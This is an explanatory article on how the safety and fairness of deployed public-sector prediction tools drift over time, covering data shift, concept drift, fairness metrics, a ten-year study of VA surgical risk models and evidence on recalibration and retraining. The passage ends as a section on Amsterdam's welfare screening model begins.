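# How a deployed AI system's safety and fairness can change over time, and how public bodies monitor for it

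## Why a tool that passed its tests can later fail them

Public bodies use AI tools to help decide which welfare claims to investigate, which patients to call back for tests, and which defendants to release before trial. Most of these tools turn what an agency knows about a case into a score and flag the case if the score is high enough. Before launch, someone tests the tool on past cases, counts its mistakes, and checks whether they affect one group more than another. If the results look acceptable, the tool goes live.

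A test measures how a tool performs at one time on one set of data. A year later, the agency may be giving it different cases, staff may have learned to rely on it or ignore it, someone may have changed a setting, and the vendor may have replaced the model. The error rates that led to its approval may no longer hold, or may hold only for some people.

Values alignment drift is a change after deployment, for better or worse, in how well a tool's behaviour meets the safety and equity standards set for it. The values are the ordinary ones of public service, such as openness, equity, fairness and accountability. SSHRC's *Mapping AI value alignment practices*, a brief from Canada's funder of social research, lists these four among those that experts commonly expect of responsible AI.

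The phrase has no settled technical meaning. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, found after three workshops and a literature review that the field of monitoring AI after launch still lacks a common vocabulary. Writers use similar phrases for quite different things. *Value Drifts* (2025) is about changes in a language model's values during training, before deployment. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) is about one person's long-term use of a chatbot, whose replies gradually come to depend more on their shared history than on the latest message. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal use "alignment drift" for the hypothesis that a system that starts out aligned will generally stop being so after enough successive modifications. Bate and Lloyd (2026), in *AI can slowly shift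 an organisation's core principles*, use "value drift" for changes that can occur in an organisation's own principles as it adopts generative AI.

The closest match to values alignment drift is in *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025), which treats keeping a deployed system in line with society's values as a continuing job of measurement and correction. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, also calls alignment iterative, because the setting will change even if the first version suited it. Values alignment drift is different from goal drift, which *Technical Report* (2025), a study of language-model agents, defines as an agent's tendency to stray from its instructed goal over time. Goal drift happens within a single long task, while values alignment drift shows up across months of cases.

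### Five ways the behaviour can change

The data a tool receives can change even when nothing else does. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system for reading mammograms in the UK's National Health Service. They used data from 2016 to choose its threshold, the score above which it recalls a woman for further tests. In 2023 they ran it at 12 London screening sites without letting its output affect anyone's care. At the two services involved, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system could still separate cancers from healthy cases about as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited the cases coming in.

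Differences in equipment may explain some of these shifts. In the team's older data, the tool recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consensus of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, cites a case in which a software update to mammography equipment tripled an AI system's recall rate, although nobody had changed the AI.

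A tool's results can also change because an agency starts using it on different people. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee runs a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports how many patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. For the first year the monthly median was 19. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, and the figure jumped to 136. Among the original patients it was still only 22, so the overall figure alone would have made the model look broken.

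Users' behavior changes as well. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If staff act early on its warnings, the treatment alters the patients' physiology, clinicians order different tests, and the relationship between the tool's inputs and patients' outcomes shifts. A warning that saved someone can look exactly like a false alarm in the records. Staff may also start to trust a score too much or dismiss it out of habit, which changes their decisions even though the scores stay the same.

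A tool's results can also change when its settings do. About two weeks into the London trial, Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold to correct for a change in the data, and the tool's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Raising a threshold flags fewer people wrongly but misses more true cases, lowering it does the reverse, and the size of the effect can differ between groups. Without a log of the threshold, someone who later read the London recall figures would struggle to separate the effect of the new setting from the effect of the change in the data.

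Finally, the vendor can release a new version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one commercial product on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's breast screening programme. The older version gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. But the newer version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the recalls that had turned out to be false alarms, up from 25.2%, and it did no better on cancers that surfaced between screenings. If a clinic had built its routine around the top score, the update would change which women that routine applied to somewhat.

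### Data shift and concept drift

Statisticians describe a caseload by its joint distribution, P(x, y), which records how often each combination of features x and outcome y turns up. The features are what the tool receives, such as age, income or the pixels of an X-ray. The outcome is what it tries to predict. The distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

Data shift is a change in P(x), the mix of cases a tool receives, compared with the cases it was built or tested on. Concept drift is a change in the relation between a case's features and the outcome, written as P(y given x), the chance of outcome y for a case with features x.

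Rotalinti and colleagues illustrate data shift with a hypothetical tool that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech. Its developers train it on native English speakers from one region. When a health service deploys it nationally, it starts flagging healthy people whose accents were not in its training data. Covid-19 vaccination could cause concept drift. It made patients of the same age with the same infection less likely to die, so a model trained on data from before vaccination would overstate their risk.

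Data shift and concept drift call for different evidence and different repairs. An agency can detect data shift by comparing this month's inputs with last year's, but to detect concept drift it needs to know how cases turned out. Under data shift alone, predictions for individual cases may still be right even as the number of people above the threshold rises or falls. Concept drift makes the predictions themselves wrong, so someone has to recalibrate or retrain the model. A fall in measured performance does not by itself show which has happened, and Rotalinti and colleagues regard working out how much each contributed as an open problem. They also classify a changed threshold as concept drift, which is a little odd because a new threshold changes neither the cases nor their outcomes.

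The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is the average of P(y given x) over P(x), so a change in either factor can move it. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) therefore splits the distribution into P(y) × P(x given y) instead. In its model, the base rate changes by different amounts in different groups, while people with the outcome look the same to the tool as before. For example, a disease might become more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. This assumption is restrictive, and it is most plausible when the underlying risk or exposure has changed and little else has, but it shows clearly how a tool's performance can drift when the tool itself has not changed.

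### Counting the mistakes

Once the outcomes are known, each case falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. A true positive is a case that the tool flagged and that had the outcome. A false positive was flagged but did not have the outcome. A false negative had the outcome but was not flagged, and a true negative was not flagged and did not have the outcome.

The usual measures are ratios of these counts, and they differ mainly in which group they divide by. The selection rate is the share of all cases that the tool flags. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, which equals 100% minus specificity. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome.

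Even specialists can confuse the terms "false positive rate" and "false discovery rate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as wrong flags divided by all flags, which is the false discovery rate. When an agency publishes either number, readers can check the denominator to see which rate it is.

Calibration is a property of the score, not the flag. A tool is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed outcome rates, so that about 30% of the people it assigns a 30% risk have the outcome. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a version for groups, which requires that people with the same score be equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

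To compare groups over time, choose one measure m and two groups, A and B. The fairness gap at time t is

G(t) = m_A(t) − m_B(t)

and fairness drift is the change in that gap since launch, G(t) − G(0). Davis and colleagues were already using the term in 2022, for performance that drifts differently in different subpopulations, before a later study measured it over ten years of surgery on US veterans. Basir proposes measuring it as a distance between the tool's predictions now and at the start. A distance has no sign, though, so it would register a gap that is closing in the same way as one that is opening. Nor does a steady gap prove that all is well: if a tool gets worse for both groups at the same pace, fairness drift is zero and the tool has still become less safe.

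### One tool, two groups, and a falling base rate

A hypothetical tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in each of two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. At launch, 20% of each group have the outcome. Later, the base rate falls to 10% in group B but stays at 20% in group A.

| | Formula | Both groups at launch (and A later) | Group B later |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | TP | 160 | 80 |
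| False negatives | FN | 40 | 20 |
| False positives | FP | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives | TN | 720 | 810 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 20% | 10% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 24% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 33% | 53% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 88% | 89% |

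At launch, a third of the flags in each group are wrong. Later, 53% of group B's flags are wrong, although the tool has not changed. It still correctly flags the same share of the people it should find and wrongly flags the same share of everyone else. But group B now contains fewer people for the tool to find and more for it to flag by mistake, so wrong flags rise from 80 to 90 while total flags fall from 240 to 170. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would think things had improved.

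Every fairness gap was zero at launch. The gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate are still zero. The gap in selection rates is now 7 percentage points, and the gap in false discovery rates is about 20 points, with group B on the worse side. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this pattern is general under their assumption. Writing p for the base rate, they express the selection rate as

selection rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

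which is a straight line in p. Its slope is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, here 0.7, and that is why a 10-point fall in the base rate takes 7 points off the selection rate. The false discovery rate follows a curve:

false discovery rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate / selection rate

so a small change in the base rate can have a large effect, especially when the outcome is rare.

The tool also loses its calibration. When group B's base rate falls from 20% to 10%, the odds of the outcome drop from 1:4 (one person with it for every four without) to 1:9, and by Bayes' rule the odds at every score shrink by the same factor. A score that meant a 50% risk in group B at launch now means about 31%. This effect may explain much of the jump at Vanderbilt from 19 patients per true case to 136, since the broader population presumably contained a smaller share of people at risk.

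In practice, a falling base rate may also change which people have the outcome. If the obvious cases disappear first, for instance, sensitivity would change as well.

### Why the measures disagree

A flagged person in group B could reasonably say that the tool has become unfair to their group, because more than half of the flags in group B are mistaken, compared with a third in group A. The agency could reply that a person without the outcome has the same 10% chance of being wrongly flagged in either group. Both are right about the error rates, and more data would not settle whether the tool has become unfair.

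An argument of this kind about a real tool set off much of the research on algorithmic fairness. COMPAS is a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had received high-risk scores at nearly twice the rate of comparable white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered that among defendants with high-risk scores, similar shares of both groups did reoffend. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed that both sides had their sums right. The quantities obey an identity, which in the terms above reads

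false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × sensitivity

where FDR is the false discovery rate. In Broward County the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If p differs between two groups and the false discovery rate does not, then the false positive rate, the sensitivity or both must differ.

The same identity gives the false positive rate the tool would need in group B to return to one wrong flag in three while still catching 80% of true cases. That rate is 4.4%, against 10% in group A. Raising the threshold would not achieve this, because the tool would then miss more true cases. The agency would need a tool that works better for group B than for group A.

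*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a perfectly calibrated score used on two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.50 for both groups, flags are about equally reliable, with 73.1% correct in the first group and 68.5% in the second. But the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the tool misses 28.2% of true cases in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 makes its error rates roughly equal to the first group's, but a person with a 40% risk is then flagged in the second group and not in the first.

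Someone therefore has to choose among fairness criteria, which rest on different ideas of what people are owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical condition that fairness requires, since without it the same score is different evidence about different people. Babic and Johnson King ask whether the user of a tool cares equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a warning sign. In the example, that ratio is 2 in group A and rises to 4.5 in group B, so on their view the drift would need explaining, but someone who compared only error rates would not notice it.

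*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) raises serious objections to using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It points out that a group's rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group, and that making predictions for the group worse can sometimes lower its rate. Detention decisions would then look more equal on paper, while some people would be detained through bad luck rather than because they were dangerous. This is a good reason not to use the false positive rate by itself, but people wrongly classified as high risk may still have a legitimate complaint.

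The choice between equal error rates and equally reliable flags depends largely on what a flag leads to. If it leads to an investigation or a night in jail, wrong flags cause the harm. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are meant to steer people towards support, in which case the people harmed are those the tool misses. She also calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the example supports her, since the arithmetic shows the options but gives no reason to prefer one. A public body should make this value judgement openly and before launch, because it also determines what will later count as drift. In the example, the fall in group B's base rate would break a promise of equally reliable flags, even though the agency had done nothing, but would not break a promise of equal error rates.

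Equal selection rates are almost as hard to guarantee. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a tool with any predictive value cannot keep selection rates equal across groups both before and after base rates shift, unless the groups' shifts are in one exact ratio.

### Waiting for outcomes, and comparing them with something

All of these measures except the selection rate require knowing who truly had the outcome, which takes time. Label delay is the time between a prediction and when its correctness can be known. In Kelly and colleagues' main study, it was 39 months, long enough to cover the next three-yearly screening and catch cancers that everyone had missed. For the live trial, they had to use a three-month definition, which leaves those cancers out.

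Until outcomes are known, agencies watch proxies. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 works and found that operators commonly track shifts in inputs and predictions because the true outcomes are often unavailable while a system runs. In the worked example, group B's selection rate falls from 24% to 17% immediately, long before anyone can count wrong flags. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the agency can calculate the new base rate as (17 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 10%. Asiaee and Aryan show that such estimates are sound as long as their assumption holds. But the selection rate would also be 17% if the base rate were still 20% and the tool's sensitivity had fallen to 45%. The agency needs outcomes to tell whether the group has fewer true cases or the tool now misses more than half of them.

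The other requirement is a baseline, the measurements at launch against which later ones are compared. Because the measures give conflicting results, it is safest to keep the four counts for each group, from which any of the measures can be calculated later. The counts need to be large enough to be reliable. Kelly and colleagues' live trial covered 9,266 women but found only 73 cancers, so week-to-week swings made real drift hard to spot, and a single ethnic group or age band would have contributed only a handful of those cancers.

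A baseline also needs a date, because fairness can change before a new tool arrives. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines Cook County, Illinois, which values homes for property tax and keeps those values in force for about three years. Cheaper homes had long been valued too high relative to their sale prices. Liu measures this with a slope that would be zero if cheap and expensive homes had the same ratio of valuation to price. In the county's southern suburbs, the slope went from −0.46 to −0.38 while valuations stayed the same, because prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods were catching up with them. When a machine-learning system took over there in 2023, it had no detectable effect on the slope. In Chicago, two years earlier, the same system had removed about half of the distortion. An evaluator who compared the southern suburbs in 2023 with their 2017 baseline would have credited the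 new system with an improvement that had mostly already happened because of changes in house prices.

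## Surgical risk models for US veterans: ten years of fairness drift

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides hospital care to military veterans and keeps their records in one national database. The records show what staff knew about each patient before an operation and what happened afterwards, so researchers can count a model's mistakes year after year. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used these records in *Emerging algorithmic bias* to track fairness gaps in three surgical risk models every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

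The study was a retrospective simulation, and none of the three models was in clinical use. The researchers trained them on operations from 2013, then ran them on the records of later operations. No surgeon saw the scores, so staff reactions cannot explain any drift, and neither can a vendor's new release. It must have come from changes in the patients, their care, the way hospitals recorded that care, or the researchers' own updates to the models.

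The models follow the design of a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons. Surgeons have used the calculator for more than ten years to explain the risk of complications to patients before they consent to an operation. The College has updated it repeatedly and announces recent changes in a banner, as Davis and colleagues noted in 2022. But the College has not used fairness to decide when to update its models or to judge the updated versions.

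### Three models and their starting gaps

Each model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. One predicts death within 30 days of surgery, another an unplanned return to hospital, and the third a new case of pneumonia. The models use only information from before the operation, including chronic illnesses, vital signs and the type of procedure, and do not use race or ethnicity.

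The data cover 1,739,666 operations on 1,041,947 patients. Of the 172,345 operations from 2013, the researchers used 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing at launch. Over the following decade, women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Deaths stayed near 1% and pneumonia near 2%, apart from some odd figures in 2020, when the pandemic began.

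Each model had a single threshold for all patients, set where the average of sensitivity and specificity was highest. The thresholds were a predicted risk of 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. Because these outcomes were rare, most flags were wrong even at launch, when the false discovery rate was 96% for death, 82% for readmission and 92% for pneumonia.

All three models were more accurate for women than for men at launch, by 12.5 percentage points for death, 9.6 for readmission and 9.0 for pneumonia. This was only partly an advantage for women, because the models wrongly flagged fewer healthy women but also missed more of the women who fell ill. Women had fewer complications than men, so presumably fewer of them scored above the common threshold. When 98% of patients do not get pneumonia, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity and barely reflects missed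 cases. Sensitivity was 13.8 points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 17.9 points lower in the pneumonia model.

The starting gaps by race were much smaller. The model for death was 2.0 points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, and the model for pneumonia was 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients. The model for readmission showed no clear difference.

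None of the models showed a difference by race or sex in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, whatever the threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found the same pattern in 117 models that read chest X-rays. Among patients within the same hospital, none of the models had a significant race gap in AUC, but 114 had a significant race gap in false positive rates. The gaps appeared when a shared threshold turned scores into yes-or-no answers. Anything that shifts scores relative to a fixed threshold can therefore change a fairness gap, even if the model ranks both groups as well as before.

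### How the maintenance procedure works

Davis and colleagues followed two versions of each model. They left one as it was in 2013 and maintained the other with an updating procedure. Sharon Davis, the lead author, had developed the parts of this procedure in a doctoral thesis, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*.

The procedure starts with a dynamic calibration curve. An ordinary calibration curve plots the outcome rates that analysts observed against the risks that the model predicted, for one batch of past cases. The dynamic version moves as outcomes arrive. In its simplest form it is

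logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. Each time a patient's outcome becomes known, an algorithm called online stochastic gradient descent moves the curve's coefficients a small step towards values that would have fitted that patient better. A companion method, Adam, controls the size of the steps. Older patients gradually lose their influence, so the curve describes how the model has been doing lately.

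A prediction's calibration error is its distance from the current curve. The second part of the procedure, a drift detector called Adwin (short for "adaptive windowing"), keeps a window of recent errors and compares its older and newer stretches. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, Adwin discards the older stretch. Davis and colleagues used a one-sided version, which raises an alarm only when the errors have grown. The remaining stretch then supplies the cases for repairing the model. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team works, reported that the system was highly accurate on simulated data. It contrasted the system with the common practice of updating models on a fixed schedule, which can waste effort and sometimes makes a model worse.

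After an alarm, a statistical test chooses among four options. Writing s for the logit of the model's current prediction, they are:

| Option | New logit | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | s | None |
| Intercept correction | a + s | Multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor |
| Linear recalibration | a + b × s | Also spreads predictions out or pulls them together |
| Flexible recalibration | f(s), a smooth curve | Corrects some levels of risk more than others |

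An intercept correction of −0.69, for example, halves everyone's odds. The test comes from *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019). It balances accuracy against simplicity, because an elaborate correction fitted to a few cases can fit noise. In simulations, it usually selected an intercept correction when outcome rates had changed, and little or no correction when only the mix of patients had. It selected a full refit of the model when the relation between features and outcomes had changed. On real VA admissions, when there were few recent cases, it selected simpler updates than later performance seemed to justify.

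The updating procedure in the surgical study did not include refitting. It could correct the scores but could not relearn which patients were at risk, so it could not fully remedy concept drift. It also ignored groups at every step. The alarm depended on calibration across all patients, and each update was tested on all patients. Davis and colleagues chose this design because hospitals that maintain their models generally do so for the whole population.

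### What happened to the gaps

Accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three original models, most in the readmission model. The maintenance procedure recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Each needed its first correction in 2014, the year after training. Updating kept the calibration of the death and pneumonia models steady but did not restore their accuracy. It restored both accuracy and calibration in the readmission model.

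Despite this success, the updated readmission model had lower sensitivity than at launch. As the original model aged, its sensitivity had risen while its accuracy fell, which is what happens when a model flags too many people. Readmissions were becoming rarer, so the model probably overstated the risk. Recalibration then lowered the scores. If the threshold stays the same, lower scores mean that the model flags fewer patients, so its sensitivity falls.

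The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three original models. Women had started ahead, so men fell further behind. Updating had a different effect on this gap in each model:

| Model | Years of recalibration | Women's lead in accuracy at launch | Lead over time, original model | Lead over time, with updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2014, 2018 | 12.5 points | Widened | Widened less |
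| Readmission | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) | 9.6 points | Widened | Stayed near its launch level |
| Pneumonia | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) | 9.0 points | Widened | Widened about as much |

Davis and colleagues' statistical test found no difference between the pneumonia model's trends with and without updating (p = 0.73 to 0.75). It therefore does not support the claim in their discussion that updating partly reduced the widening.

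The pneumonia model also had the clearest drift in fairness by race. Its accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. In the 2013 test it had been slightly more accurate for Black patients, but it later became less accurate for them than for white patients. Accuracy was presumably equal at some point, so a comparison in the middle of the decade might have found no difference. Updating the model raised accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The readmission model's overall performance drifted more than that of the other two models, but its fairness by race stayed stable.

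For pneumonia, the gap between Black and white patients opened in accuracy and specificity, but the maintenance procedure tracked calibration, which did not provide early warning of it. The calibration gap between the two groups showed no significant trend in any model, with or without updating, though it jumped for pneumonia and readmission in 2023.

The pneumonia model also became fairer between men and women in calibration but less fair in accuracy over the same years. Davis and colleagues measured calibration with an index of the average distance between predicted and observed risks. In the original model, this distance stayed steady for women and grew for men, which narrowed the gap between them. A hospital that had promised equal calibration could have reported progress, even though calibration had not improved for women and had worsened for men.

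Updating the models then reversed the apparent progress, because it improved calibration more for men than for women. In later years, the updated pneumonia model had a larger calibration gap than the original. The readmission model showed a similar pattern, but the widening was not statistically significant. Both updated models were better calibrated for men and no worse for women, which most people would prefer to a smaller gap. A fairness gap is hard to interpret without each group's own figures.

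### Why a correction for everyone suits the majority

An intercept correction sets the total number of predicted cases equal to the total number observed. About 91% of the operations were on men, so these totals mostly reflect men's outcomes.

A hypothetical hospital has 9,000 male and 1,000 female patients. Its model predicts pneumonia in 3% of the men and 2% of the women, and at first both predictions are accurate. Then better care lowers the men's rate to 2%, while the women's rate stays the same.

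| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases predicted before the update | 270 | 20 | 290 |
| Cases observed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Cases predicted after an intercept correction | 186 | 14 | 200 |

The correction cuts everyone's odds by about a third. The predicted total is now right and the men's predictions are nearly right, but the model understates the women's risk by almost a third, which it had predicted correctly before the update. At a fixed threshold, it would also miss more of the women who get pneumonia. The effect in the veterans' data was milder. Updating the pneumonia model improved calibration for women, but less than for men.

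Linear and flexible recalibration do not solve the problem, because they also give the same new score to any two patients who had the same old score. If men with a score of 4% now have a risk of 3%, and women with that score have a risk of 4%, no single recalibration curve can be accurate for both.

A drift detector that tracks the average error across all patients is also less sensitive to changes among women. If calibration errors started out the same size in both groups and then doubled among women only, the average would rise by about 9%, which the detector might well treat as noise. If they doubled among men only, it would rise by about 91%. A model can therefore deteriorate for a minority for a long time before anyone investigates, and the eventual repair will fit the majority best.

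Davis and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to state in advance how fair they expect each model to be, and how they will weigh a gain for the whole population against a loss for a subgroup. They also call for drift detectors and updating methods that take subgroups into account.

### How far to trust the trends

Although the study covered 1.7 million operations, it had little data for some groups in each quarter. It had about 3,700 operations on women per quarter. At the average death rate, fewer than 40 of these women would have died, and women died less often than average. In the 2013 test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the death model's sensitivity between women and men ran from 22.5 points lower for women to 21.5 points higher. The most serious error, failing to identify a woman who will die, was therefore almost unmeasured. There were too few Asian, Pacific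 Islander and Native American patients for any comparison, so the findings on race cover only Black and white patients.

The researchers ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number, but partly compensated by reporting trends at p < 0.01, a stricter threshold than usual. Nine performance measures, three models, two versions of each model and two comparisons make 108 possible trends in gaps, of which about one would pass that threshold by chance. The sex gap widened in all three models, which is unlikely to be chance. An isolated result in one model deserves more caution, and Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested for straight-line trends, a method that is poor at detecting a gap that opens and closes again.

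Finally, the study measured how well the models performed and did not measure their effect on patients. The scores did not change anyone's care, and a wider accuracy gap harms patients only if someone acts on the flags.

The VA does use another risk score, the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which covers more than five million veterans in primary care and estimates each one's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the score with its original formula for 2016 to 2020 and examined the highest-scoring 10%, a group that VA offices use in planning and quality reports. They found no significant drift before the pandemic. Over the whole period, the share of this group who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number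 of false positives grew by an estimated 18,288.

Most of this follows from a falling base rate, as in the earlier example of group B. The share of veterans with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. At a constant sensitivity of 48%, that alone would lower the share of correct flags to about 14%. The selection rate would not have shown this, because a threshold set at the 90th percentile always flags 10% of people.

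### Does full retraining do better?

Recalibration mostly preserves a model's ranking of patients. Retraining refits the model, so it can learn new relations between features and outcomes, and in principle it could improve predictions for a particular group as well as for patients overall. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict in which weeks young people with type 1 diabetes will have repeated episodes of severely high blood sugar. Their four datasets held about 11,300 weekly records from 496 participants under 20. They split each dataset into six chronological batches and compared four strategies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on a random sample of all earlier data, and retraining on all earlier data. The table gives the average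 gap in sensitivity between two groups, in percentage points.

| Groups compared by | No retraining | Latest batch | Random sample | All earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

In every row of the table, retraining on all earlier data gave smaller gaps than never retraining. It also raised the average AUC from about 0.60 to about 0.65. This is more encouraging than the veterans' results, where updating sometimes left gaps unchanged, possibly because these models could relearn the relation between features and outcomes. But the gap in AUC by caregiver's education grew from 0.07 to 0.10.

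The averages reported by Bilionis and colleagues do not support their claim that retraining on the latest batch consistently amplified disparities. Retraining this way produced the smallest gap of the four strategies for sex, and was worse than leaving the model alone only for age. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 participants, so a batch held perhaps 15 to 30, and a model trained on so few people will be erratic. The gaps are also absolute values, which noise raises on average, so the average gap would be above zero even if the model treated both groups identically.

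Their most useful measure may be how often a prediction flipped between one version of the model and the next, which fairness gaps don't capture. Up to 7% of predictions flipped between versions. Predictions flipped more than a fifth of the time for 5.4% of participants in lower-income households, compared with 3.6% in higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older children, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. Advice that changes with each release is itself a problem for a family deciding how closely to watch a child's blood sugar, and the model's overall accuracy may not reveal it.

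Outside medicine, *Time to Fake It* (2026) trained deepfake detectors on a series of datasets, then tested them again on the earlier ones. Fairness between demographic groups had often worsened. With GradMatch, one of the more elaborate training methods, it sometimes worsened more than it did with plain training on each dataset in turn.

An update can also add a new kind of information. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated such an update with 78,475 emergency department visits. Their model predicted which patients would need to be admitted to hospital, three hours after they arrived. They compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then.

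The laboratory results improved the model overall. The 20% of patients with the highest scores included 38.4% of those whom the hospital later admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, the share included fell from 18.8% to 4.2%. In this experiment the model had mainly learned that patients without tests tend to be less ill. That is true on average, and it made their predicted risks more accurate. Their average prediction fell from 33.9% to 26.7%, closer to the 22.7% who were admitted. But it also moved the seriously ill patients among them down the ranking, behind patients with tests. The pneumonia model for veterans showed the same conflict, with calibration and another measure of fairness moving in opposite directions.

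Siddappa and colleagues found the loss in every race, age, sex and insurance group they checked. It was proportionally largest for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, whose catch rate fell from 6.3% to 0.7%. At a second hospital, with 100,000 visits, Black patients had the largest proportional loss, from 14.9% to 1.6%. They were also the group least likely to have had tests within three hours, so differences in how soon staff ordered tests affected who appeared on the list.

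### Corrections by group

Methods that changed the model recovered only part of what untested patients had lost. Siddappa and colleagues recovered more by leaving the model unchanged and reserving places on the list for untested patients, in the same share they had held under ordinary retraining. This amounts to giving untested patients a separate threshold. The catch rate for these patients returned to 18.7%, while the overall rate fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%. The method worked less well for untested Black patients, whose catch rate was 11.7%, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining, because it reserves places for untested patients as a whole and does not determine how those places are divided among them.

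Recalibrating each group separately would fix the worked example above, since women would get their own intercept, but it would not necessarily equalise error rates. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested separate thresholds and separate recalibration on synthetic patients. Separate thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Separate recalibration made the predictions better calibrated but narrowed that gap in only 19 runs. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found a clearer benefit in lending, where recalibration by group reduced the gap in selection rates by 2.6 points through a simulated recession, with no change in AUC. The two results are compatible because selection rates measure the share of each group that a lender approves, not how often the model is wrong.

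Some gaps have persisted despite all of these methods. The VA's CAN score somewhat understates the risk of death for Black veterans, so it misses more of those at risk. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans*, researchers reweighted the data and even fitted separate models by race, but the difference in missed cases remained. They suspect the score lacks information it needs, such as details of veterans' social circumstances, which retraining on the existing records could not supply.

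## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: a bias that reversed in live use

Unlike in the veterans' study, officials in Amsterdam acted on the model's scores. For a few months in 2023, a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) screened real applications for welfare benefits and selected which ones investigators should examine. In earlier tests it had wrongly flagged too many migrants and men, and the city had corrected the bias against migrants. In live use it wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women instead.

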